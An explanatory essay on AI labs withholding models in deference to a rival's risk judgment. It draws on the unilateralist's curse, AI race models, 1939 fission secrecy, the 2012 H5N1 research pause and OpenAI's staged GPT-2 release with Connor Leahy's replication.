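# When AI developers defer to a rival's caution without sharing it

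## What it means to defer to a rival's judgment of risk

AI companies hold back some systems because they are unfinished or would not sell, and others because they consider them dangerous. Occasionally, a company holds back a system because a competitor considers it dangerous. If the company still thinks the danger is smaller than the competitor does, it is deferring to the competitor's judgment of risk. This matters because more than one company can usually build a given system, and one company's caution achieves little if another releases an equivalent.

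Suppose that lab A trains a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails in any language. A's researchers conclude that criminals would use it on a large scale, so A announces that it won't release the model. Lab B has already built an equally good one. B's researchers read the announcement and aren't persuaded, because they think spam filters will cope and fraudsters already write well enough. B still doesn't release its model, because A thinks a release would be dangerous and B does not want to overrule A on behalf of everyone else.

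B's decision counts as deference to A if three conditions hold: B could have released the model, B judged the risk to be smaller than A did, and B held back because of A's judgment. The third condition means that B would have released the model if A had not been worried about the emails. It is the hardest to meet, because B might think the danger is smaller than A does but still too great for a release, and would then have held back whatever A thought.

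*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) discusses a philosophical precursor of this idea. It considers groups in which any one well-meaning member can act alone, so the most optimistic member ends up deciding for all, which is the "curse" of the title. Members can pool their data and reasoning and hope to agree, revise their beliefs because others disagree, or keep their beliefs and defer only in what they do. Lab B takes the third option, which the paper summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought".

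An awkward middle case arises when A's alarm leads B to raise its own estimate of the risk. B may reason that A's researchers are competent and have looked hard, so their alarm is evidence. If B's new estimate is high enough that it would withhold the model on its own judgment, the two no longer disagree and B is not deferring. But holding back still counts as deference if B's estimate has risen and it would still release the model on its own judgment.

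Such disagreements can last, even between careful people. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on their tolerance for risk, their surroundings and how they intend to release it. Testing can't always resolve the disagreement. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. So B may have no test that would reassure A.

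### Deference and its look-alikes

The same outcome, two models that nobody outside can use, can come about in other ways.

A's researchers might send B the results of a trial in which volunteers fell for the emails far more often than anyone had expected. B's researchers repeat the trial, get the same result and change their minds. A has then persuaded B, which now acts on its own revised estimate of the risk. If A later becomes less cautious, B still has its reasons for caution, but it would have no reason left if it had only been deferring to A.

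Or B might have decided against release a month before A's announcement because its lawyers worried about lawsuits from fraud victims. Neither lab influenced the other, and they made no agreement. This is parallel restraint, which is easy to mistake for deference when A announces first.

A subtler version of this works through what risk assessors call marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already obtain. Tse and colleagues hold that an open model adds very little if it only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities. If A had published its email writer, B's copy would have made almost no difference to criminals. Because A withheld it, B's would be the first on the market. A's conduct may therefore lead B to see more danger in releasing than it otherwise would have, even if B gives A's opinion no weight.

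In commercial imitation, B copies a business decision and needs no view about fraud. B may wait because it loses no customers by waiting while A is not selling anything, or because A's announcement earned admiring press coverage and B wants similar coverage.

Holding back under compulsion fails the first test. If a statute, a regulator's order or a contract with an investor bars the release, B could not have gone ahead, whatever it thinks of A's judgment. An agreement between the labs can begin as deference and become compulsion. Suppose B respects A's judgment and signs a promise to hold its model back for a year. B defers when it signs. If B regrets the promise in the eleventh month and would release the model but for the contract, it is acting under compulsion from then on.

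Real decisions mix these motives. For *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) surveyed practitioners about AI projects their organisations had dropped, and respondents usually named several kinds of reason for a single decision. Deference can be one of several reasons, and it is then useful to ask whether the others would have been enough without it.

### What a lab holds back

"Release" covers several different acts, and how much B gives up by deferring depends on which of them it forgoes. A model here means a program, such as the one behind a chatbot, that takes in text or images and produces more. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. Developing a leading model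 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whereas a model whose weights are public can be downloaded.

The same report describes a scale of access to models. The most closed models can be used only by their developer. Models that people can use only through an app are more open, followed by models that customers' own software can query over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Developers give more access when they let anyone download the weights, and the most when they also publish the training data and code.

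The big step on this scale is making the weights public. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit how fast people use it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over each downloaded copy. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person will look for a copy saved elsewhere. Safety training offers limited protection because a user with the weights can undo it by training the model further on a small number of harmful examples.

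B can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't take them back. If it defers for six months and then decides that A was too nervous, it has lost six months, whereas it can do very little if it publishes the weights and later decides that A was right.

Restricted access is an option between the extremes, in which the developer lets only vetted users run the model and withholds the weights. The Chinese company Z.AI began this way with its model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A lab in B's position can therefore defer in part, for example by serving hospitals or security firms before the public.

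In a staged release, the developer publishes a small version of a model first and larger ones later, watching for harm in between. OpenAI released the four sizes of its text generator GPT-2 this way over nine months in 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that performance tends to improve with size, so experience with a weaker model can inform decisions about a stronger one. But a harm that requires the full-sized model will not show up while only smaller versions are available.

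Some later publications, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "staged release" to mean opening the same model to progressively larger groups. That is closer to restricted access that loosens over time, and it can fail if the model's weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before it published the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later.

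Even a lab that keeps its weights secure may not keep the capability to itself, because other people can replicate a withheld model from its published description. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated actors could reproduce the GPT-2 results whether or not OpenAI released the rest. Labs often reach B's position through replication. Replication also limits how much B's restraint can achieve, since a lab C with the same description and enough computers may be a few months behind. If A published a detailed account of its method along with its warning, it held back less than the announcement suggested.

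### The problem of evidence

To identify deference, an outsider has to know what B could do, what B believed and why B acted, and companies seldom disclose this. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of AI incidents that held 2,109 entries in October 2025 and found 91, under 5% of the total, in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 77 of the 91, the system was already in use. The public record of abandoned systems therefore consists mostly of withdrawals, because a model that was never released generates no complaints or news stories.

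The recorded reasons may also be unrepresentative. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of those 91 public cases, but in only 3 of the 17 that Chappidi and Singh collected from practitioners, who cited technical trouble and lack of resources far more often. The comparison is rough, because the survey was tiny, five of its 17 cases were projects that respondents thought should have stopped but had not, and a database of controversies will naturally contain many ethical concerns. Still, the public cases alone would give a reader a very different idea of why organisations stop. Official statements can also leave out reasons. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, had objected that it produced misinformation, but when the project ended, the university's spokesperson publicly discussed only the cost of maintaining it.

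Historians of other technologies face the same difficulty. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas lists many weapons and machines that governments considered but did not build, and warns that the list is probably an undercount because it includes only documented cases. Maas adds that people tend to dismiss such cases later by assuming the technology would never have worked. With AI companies, it is just as tempting to mistake failure for restraint, because a lab that could not get its model to work has every reason to say it chose not to release it.

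The reasons a developer gives publicly for caution can flatter it in other ways. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, accusing Anthropic of having marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Her accusation proves nothing about any particular decision, but the incentive exists, because a developer that warns about its own model makes itself look conscientious and its product look powerful. By contrast, few companies would want to announce that they disagreed with a competitor and followed its lead anyway, and a lab that did so would probably rather say that it had reached the same conclusion independently. Some restraint that looks independent must therefore be deference.

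Good evidence that company B deferred to company A's judgment of risk is a dated statement of disagreement followed by restraint. B says on the record that it thinks the risk is smaller than A does, and then doesn't release a model it demonstrably has. The date matters because once a third company has released a similar model without disaster, people may remember having been less worried than they were. The restraint matters because a statement alone is easy to make. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has asked how governments can credibly assess intentions in AI when companies' motives may diverge from those of the state. Forgone sales are at least harder to fake than a press release. Even if B goes quiet a week after A, though, the disagreement and the restraint don't prove that B held back because of A's caution. Showing that takes some account of the reasoning from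 B's own people, such as internal emails or interviews with former staff.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* offers a model for comparing cases. It collects episodes in which someone passed up a valuable technology because of harms that would have fallen on others, and it explicitly allows for "risks the decisionmaker does not believe in". For each episode its researchers set out to record how much value the actor gave up and what caused the restraint. Where the restraint concerns a rival's judgment, four questions need answers:

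1. Who deferred to whom? The answer should name a particular party and a particular judgment, since a general mood of caution in the industry is not something a company can defer to.
2. What did it cost? A lab that shelves a product nobody wanted has given up very little, whatever it says about its motives.
3. How could anyone check? Outsiders may be able to see that a product is missing from the market, but not whether the company went on using it internally.
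4. What ended it? Restraint is often temporary, and Chappidi and Singh excluded many apparent abandonments because the system had come back, sometimes in another city or with one feature removed.

The ending can also help to identify the motive, because each kind of restraint ought to give way to something different.

| Why B held back | What should lead B to release |
|---|---|
| Deference | A withdraws or softens its warning |
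| Persuasion | New evidence lowers B's own estimate of the risk |
| Parallel restraint | B's own reason lapses, whatever A now thinks |
| Commercial imitation | Waiting starts to cost B customers or prestige |
| Compulsion | The law changes or the contract runs out |

A secret most often loses its value when lab C releases a model, and that release makes most of these explanations hard to tell apart. It takes away B's customers, lowers the marginal risk of B's own model, and leaves B little to protect if it was deferring. If B releases its model the week after C does, the timing rules out compulsion but little else.

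## The case for deferring, and its critics, before 2019

The best-known argument for deferring rests on the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic member of a group to decide for everyone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas set out the argument in a 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, and named the curse after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The journal version followed in 2016.

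### The model

Suppose N actors could each do the same thing, such as publish a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for everyone, and the act is worth the same amount, V, whoever does it. Nobody knows V, but each actor has an estimate equal to V plus an independent random error. An actor that trusts its own estimate acts whenever that estimate is above zero.

Let the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let V be −1, so that the act does harm. A single actor goes wrong only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 0.16. It refrains with a probability of about 0.84. Five actors all refrain with a probability of 0.84⁵, or about 0.42, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

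1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

With ten actors, none of them reckless, selfish or biased, the chance is about 0.82. This is because the highest estimate decides the outcome, and it tends to rise as the group grows, even though the average does not.

A majority vote would nearly remove the problem. If the five act only when at least three of them have positive estimates, the probability that the harmful act goes ahead is about 0.03.

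The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one actor can block an act. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. If V is +1, so that the act does good, and each member has a 0.16 probability of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 0.58.

| Rule for five actors | Chance that a harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act (+1) does not |
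|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One chosen actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All pool their estimates and use the average | 1% | 1% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Deferring to the most cautious party is therefore a different rule from deferring to the group. A lab that holds back whenever any other lab objects gives every other lab a veto. Under the paper's "principle of conformity", actors should instead become less likely to act alone and less likely to block alone, until the group as a whole errs in neither direction. If four labs out of five would release a model and the fifth objects, the principle favours release.

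A veto can still be the better rule when the potential harm is much larger than the benefit. Suppose five actors face harmful and beneficial acts equally often and misjudge each kind 16% of the time. A veto then beats a majority vote if a harmful act does more than about 18 times as much damage as a beneficial act does good. An engineered pandemic could easily exceed that ratio, though fraudulent emails might not. If only two labs have the model and they disagree, there is no majority to defer to. In that case, with the same error rates, if the possible harm exceeds the possible benefit, a veto is better than letting either lab go ahead.

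### Three ways to lift the curse

One remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning until they agree. But they may not know who the others are, and if they disagree about whether to share dangerous information, discussing it may require sharing it. Even well-informed people also continue to disagree.

Another remedy is for each actor to correct its own estimate, as a careful bidder does by bidding less than the item seems to be worth. An actor's decision to go ahead changes the outcome only if everyone else has decided against, so the actor should ask what the act is probably worth given that all the others think it a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction when V itself is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54. With four, the threshold is 1. At that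 threshold, at least one of the four goes ahead with an act worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they trust their raw estimates, and all four reject an act worth +1 about 6% of the time. The actors don't need to communicate, but they do need to know roughly how many of them there are.

Only the paper's remaining remedy, moral deference, requires an actor to go against its own judgment, by following a rule about who decides. Almost any rule works if it takes the decision away from the most optimistic actor. The paper's deliberately silly example is to let the tallest person choose. More practical rules are to obey existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if they cannot communicate, to imagine how such a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they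 could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Sensible people might not need such rules. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the mathematics but points out, correctly, that the curse afflicts only actors who fail to correct their estimates. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this correction themselves, but they doubt that people can carry it out.

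Experiments on a related problem support their doubt. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) revisits a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman in which a buyer bids for an item whose value only the seller knows. The item is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer as to the seller, who accepts any bid that at least matches the seller's own value. Sellers therefore accept low bids only for low-value items, and a careful buyer takes this into account. In one version of the game, a buyer who does so should bid 3.00 and one who doesn't should bid 3.56, but participants bid even more than 3.56. In another version, the corresponding bids are 1.00 and 0.81, and participants bid less than 0.81. So people overbid in one version and underbid in the other, both times by more than simple neglect would predict.

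*It Only Takes One*, a 2024 preprint by Lewis and colleagues, studied the unilateralist's curse using economic games. Baldava's *Unilateralist* turned one of those games into a computer simulation. A simulation can show only what follows from its rules, so the bidding experiments are better evidence of how people behave. Those experiments suggest that an organisation worried about the curse should not rely on its staff to correct for it mentally.

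### Objections to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, because many advances began with people whose contemporaries disapproved. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. In the working paper, they also considered Galileo, who on this principle perhaps ought to have obeyed the Church, and called the implication "embarrassing for our argumentation". They left Galileo out of the journal version.

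"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that people may remember the rebels who turned out to be right better than those who did damage. It also suggests that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public, though an actor who can choose the voters can usually find a majority. Its most substantial reply is that earlier societies suppressed dissent so heavily that the curse may have helped by counteracting the pressure to conform. But this reply weakens the principle wherever that pressure survives, and even according to the working paper, removing the curse alone could then make matters worse.

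*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a later essay, argues that pressure to conform persists through loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost funding and lost promotions, and that a general rule of conformity would add to it. The essay holds that where real caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger, so anyone who wants restraint should argue from the specific harm.

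That is good advice for lab A, which should explain what it fears, but it is less helpful to lab B, which has heard the explanation and disagrees. The essay's account of social pressure also fits companies poorly, because a company that releases a popular product usually gains customers and prestige.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who are too optimistic about their own ideas. Such individual errors do little damage if someone can stop them later. Armstrong thinks the curse deserves attention in three areas: rare disasters, where data is scarce and estimates differ widely; unregulated products, such as leaded petrol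 in the 1920s; and new technologies. Future AI, though not the AI of 2016, belonged in all three. OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 in 2019 was the first public test of the argument for AI.

On this view, a lab has more reason to defer when its mistake would be harder to undo, so the case for deferring is stronger for published weights than for a hosted service.

The working paper includes another objection, which the journal version drops. A norm of conformity may help groups that are already powerful hold together. Mafia bosses who defer to one another form a more stable cartel, but society would be better off if they quarrelled. Similarly, a few large AI companies could agree to withhold something that would benefit the public but hurt the companies.

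### What changes between rivals

The actors in the model differ only in their estimates, but companies also want different things. If B would earn money from a release, the release is worth more to B than to the world, and B may go ahead even with a perfect estimate of the harm. Conformity can correct B's errors, but it doesn't remove this conflict of interest. B also has reason to discount a warning from A if A would profit from B not releasing.

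The errors are unlikely to be independent, since competing labs read the same research and run similar tests. If five labs made exactly the same error, they would release the harmful model 16% of the time, just as one lab would. If the errors were only partly shared, the figure would fall between 16% and 58%. Shared errors weaken the curse but also make a vote less useful, because labs that make the same mistakes add little to one another's judgment.

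A lab also doesn't usually know how many others have built the same thing. If it sets its threshold for acting as if there were two actors when there are four, it will be too bold.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models actors who do have private gains. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

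Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of watching a rival win, is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

as long as μ is less than e × n. Above that point the teams take full precautions. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 0.5 for two teams and 0.8 for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. If two teams with full enmity each learn their own capability, the risk rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

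All the teams in this race agree about the danger. They cut corners because they care who wins, so a team that adopted its rival's estimate of the risk would behave no differently. The teams are indifferent to who builds the AI only when e is zero, and the curse model assumes this indifference. Deference should therefore be easier for labs that would accept each other's success.

The two models also differ on the effect of sharing information. Under the unilateralist's curse, sharing evidence about the danger helps. In a race, knowing the teams' capabilities usually makes things worse, although Armstrong and colleagues find exceptions and note that secrecy can undermine trust. A lab that announces a model too dangerous to release gives its rivals both evidence about the danger and information about its own capabilities.

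### Fission research, 1939–40

Physicists faced a real version of the problem on the eve of the Second World War. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that a splitting uranium nucleus would release neutrons that split other nuclei, starting a chain reaction that could power a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep any findings about this from Germany.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disagreed. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it might kill you, so the disagreement was partly about how to act on a 10% chance.

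By mid-March 1939, experiments at Columbia had detected neutrons from uranium fission, and the physicists had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to delay publication, but Fermi did not. After a long argument, Fermi said that "after all this is a democracy" and agreed to abide by the majority's wish. Szilard's account describes full deference, since Fermi could have published and thought the danger smaller than the others did, but held back because they objected. He was also following a majority vote, a method Bostrom and colleagues proposed more than seventy years later.

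The silence did not last long. News arrived that Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had published the same finding, and Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard argued for continued silence, hoping that Joliot would change his mind if the Americans could read French results while the French could not read American ones.

In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart describes how close Szilard's friends then came to a wider agreement. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that secrecy would work, but agreed to go along. To protect their credit, scientists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them.

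Joliot refused in early April. His team believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed the credit to raise money for research on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would honour a pact promoted, so far as they knew, by two refugees. A misleading press release had also led them to think the Americans were already publishing. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives only one probable reason for the refusal: an American letter that had already appeared in print.

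The French also assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, though according to Weart only Columbia was running a similar experiment. They saw having many rivals as a reason to publish, since they thought someone else was bound to, whereas in the curse model more rivals are a reason for more caution. The French reasoning is sound when a rival really will go ahead, but Columbia was waiting for their answer.

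The Columbia team published soon afterwards. Later in April the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. He complied when George Pegram, the head of his department, made the same request. Pegram had authority over him, so this is a less clear case of deference. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption and turned to deuterium, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

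In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit began asking journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on fission, without any government involvement. The attempt at voluntary agreement in 1939 had failed, but persuasion and control of the journals worked. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. As France fell to the Germans, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that physicists were now nearly on a war footing.

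### The bird flu pause, 2012

In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread easily between ferrets, which suggested it might also spread between people. Ron Fouchier led the work in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led a separate study from the United States and Japan. In December the US government, on the advice of its biosecurity board, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to remove key details from the papers. Both scientists criticised the request but agreed to follow it. In January 2012 they and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals.

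In their statement, the researchers did not concede that the work was too risky. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (CIDRAP News, 2012) quotes them attributing the controversy to a "perceived fear" of an accidental release and assuring the public that trained staff had done the work in secure facilities. "It's a pity that it has come to this," Fouchier said. In February, a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing the pause until the authorities had settled the safety conditions, and the researchers agreed.

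The researchers had stopped without being persuaded, but it is less clear that they were deferring. Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues worried a government might halt the research. The US agencies that funded such work said they would observe the pause too, so scientists who depended on their grants would have found it hard to continue. Also, most of the critics were not competitors who could have run the experiments themselves. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among those able to do the work, but in this case most of the voters would have thought it safe.

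The pause lasted about a year. It did not cover publication, and both papers appeared during it. In October 2012, *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that some countries had now reviewed the safety conditions and that waiting for all of them was unreasonable. The original 39 signatories and one other scientist ended the pause in January 2013. According to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*, Kawaoka said at the press conference that two of the mutations were already circulating in wild viruses, "so that risk already exists in nature".

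The researchers decided for themselves when they had waited long enough. But Fouchier and colleagues accepted that scientists should not resume work in countries whose authorities had yet to set conditions, which left the decision in those countries to governments.

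## GPT-2 and the people who rebuilt it, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that it was not ready to publish in full. GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and by repeating this it can continue a passage for a page or more. When OpenAI's researchers gave it two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued in the style of a news report, with a name for the species and a biologist called Jorge Pérez.

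The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, as researchers usually call a model's weights when they count them. OpenAI kept that version, two middle-sized ones, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a small version with 124 million parameters. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. (In its early announcements OpenAI gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

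### Why OpenAI held the model back

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the uses that worried it: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam. It called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild and publish the model, but hoped that withholding the weights would keep the number of organisations able to do so small at first and give AI researchers time to discuss what to do about such systems. In the announcement, OpenAI did not ask anyone else to hold back, but its plan could only work if they did.

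Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation about how AI researchers share their work, gives the fullest account of what happened next. It draws on 42 interviews conducted between 2019 and 2021, most of them anonymous. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that staff had experimented with GPT-2 throughout 2018 and had begun to describe it as deep fakes for text. Some people urged them not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. The samples improved as training went on, and the interviewee remembered sitting in an airport, using the model to generate fake news about Brexit, and being alarmed at how good it was.

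The same interviewee said OpenAI also wanted to change how the field published its work while the stakes were still low, because it expected later models to be more dangerous and thought new habits would take years to form. Withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic. In January 2019, Google researchers had published a related method and mentioned writing long, realistic articles as an exciting application. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release such models in the usual way and wanted to raise the risks publicly first.

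OpenAI had two aims, to delay misuse of GPT-2 and to set a precedent for later models. A rival who thought GPT-2 harmless had no reason to care about the delay but might still care about the precedent.

### The charges of hype and secrecy

Many researchers thought the announcement was advertising. Shevlane points out that this suspicion was hard to avoid, because whatever makes a model newly dangerous usually makes it a scientific achievement too. University researchers already resented how well company labs publicised their papers, and some complained that journalists had tried GPT-2 before other scientists could.

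Others saw nothing new to fear. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had improved on the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8, "So it's dangerous now." The score was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The researcher's figure was accurate for that test, a collection of Wikipedia articles on which GPT-2 scored 17.5 and the previous best model 18.3. But the joke left out a larger improvement on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where OpenAI reported a fall from 99 to 8.6. Shevlane judges that the methods were familiar but the quality of the writing was new.

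The day after the announcement, the teaching organisation fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which narrowed the dispute to the model's size. OpenAI had released a small version of the same model, so its case for withholding the larger one depended on the additional harm that version would do. The essay noted that OpenAI itself was not confident about this.

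The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published two opposing essays. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accepted that people might misuse GPT-2, but argued that suppressing access is right only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that for GPT-2 it was unnecessary and would slow research. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that access to AI is not good in itself, and that what people use it for matters more as it becomes more powerful.

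The most practical objection was that secrecy would not last. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review in August that the staged release had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

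### Partners under contract

OpenAI did let some outsiders use the larger models. In OpenAI's report on the release, updated that November, Solaiman and colleagues name four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output.

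The partners signed an agreement that barred them from sharing the model or using it commercially. They had to report on their research every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The agreement narrowly limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited. A partner that kept the model to itself was compelled by contract, so we can't tell from its restraint whether it shared OpenAI's worries.

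Negotiating each agreement took a long time, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard form would suit everyone. They also saw a limit to the number of partners, since each new one made a leak more likely. Almost all other AI researchers had to wait for the public release. According to Shevlane, many found this offensive because they thought finding a model's dangers was their job.

OpenAI had no such control over people who built their own copies. It spoke to several of them, but Solaiman and colleagues admit that it was "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", since researchers normally keep unfinished work private. OpenAI therefore did not know how many people it needed to convince, though one of them came forward himself.

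### Connor Leahy's replication

On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2. He had never used that type of model or the specialised chips before. The work took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. A Google programme that lends computing power to researchers let him use it for free and gave him more whenever he mentioned running short. He later valued what he had used at about $43,000.

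He said he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He set out his reasons in a companion essay of about 11,000 words and asked readers to argue with him. One reason was that a public model might teach people to be more careful about what they believed online.

Leahy described other motives to Shevlane. He had admired OpenAI but now suspected it of hoarding information out of greed. He thought of himself as a hacker and distrusted authority, so OpenAI's warning made the model more attractive to him by making it seem forbidden. He said OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made copying it "much cooler".

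Many, perhaps most, of the people who replied to the essay wanted Leahy to go ahead. Rowan Zellers, who had just built a similar model at the University of Washington, shared the essay as evidence that OpenAI's plan was failing. Leahy had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu.

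Clark told Leahy more about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, including how Russia had spread disinformation on social media when it annexed Crimea. He found the OpenAI staff respectful and learned that they had debated the decision at length. The conversation raised Leahy's estimate of the danger, but he was still inclined to publish.

He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris said he did not expect the release itself to do much harm. A program that produces babbling text seemed to him a small matter compared with later systems, and he cared about how researchers would treat those. He thought that if laboratories faced ridicule or fell behind whenever they paused to check something, they would stop checking, and that OpenAI's delay was an early attempt to make such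 pauses normal. Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to become known as the first person to break the norm.

On 13 June Leahy (2019) announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model. He wrote that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed shared habits of caution before then. He said they should respect one another's safety concerns "even if they ultimately turn out to be wrong". He had softened some of his earlier claims about GPT-2 but still stood by most of them.

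By then he also knew that his copy was poor. With OpenAI's help he had compared the two models on three standard tests of perplexity:

| Test | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

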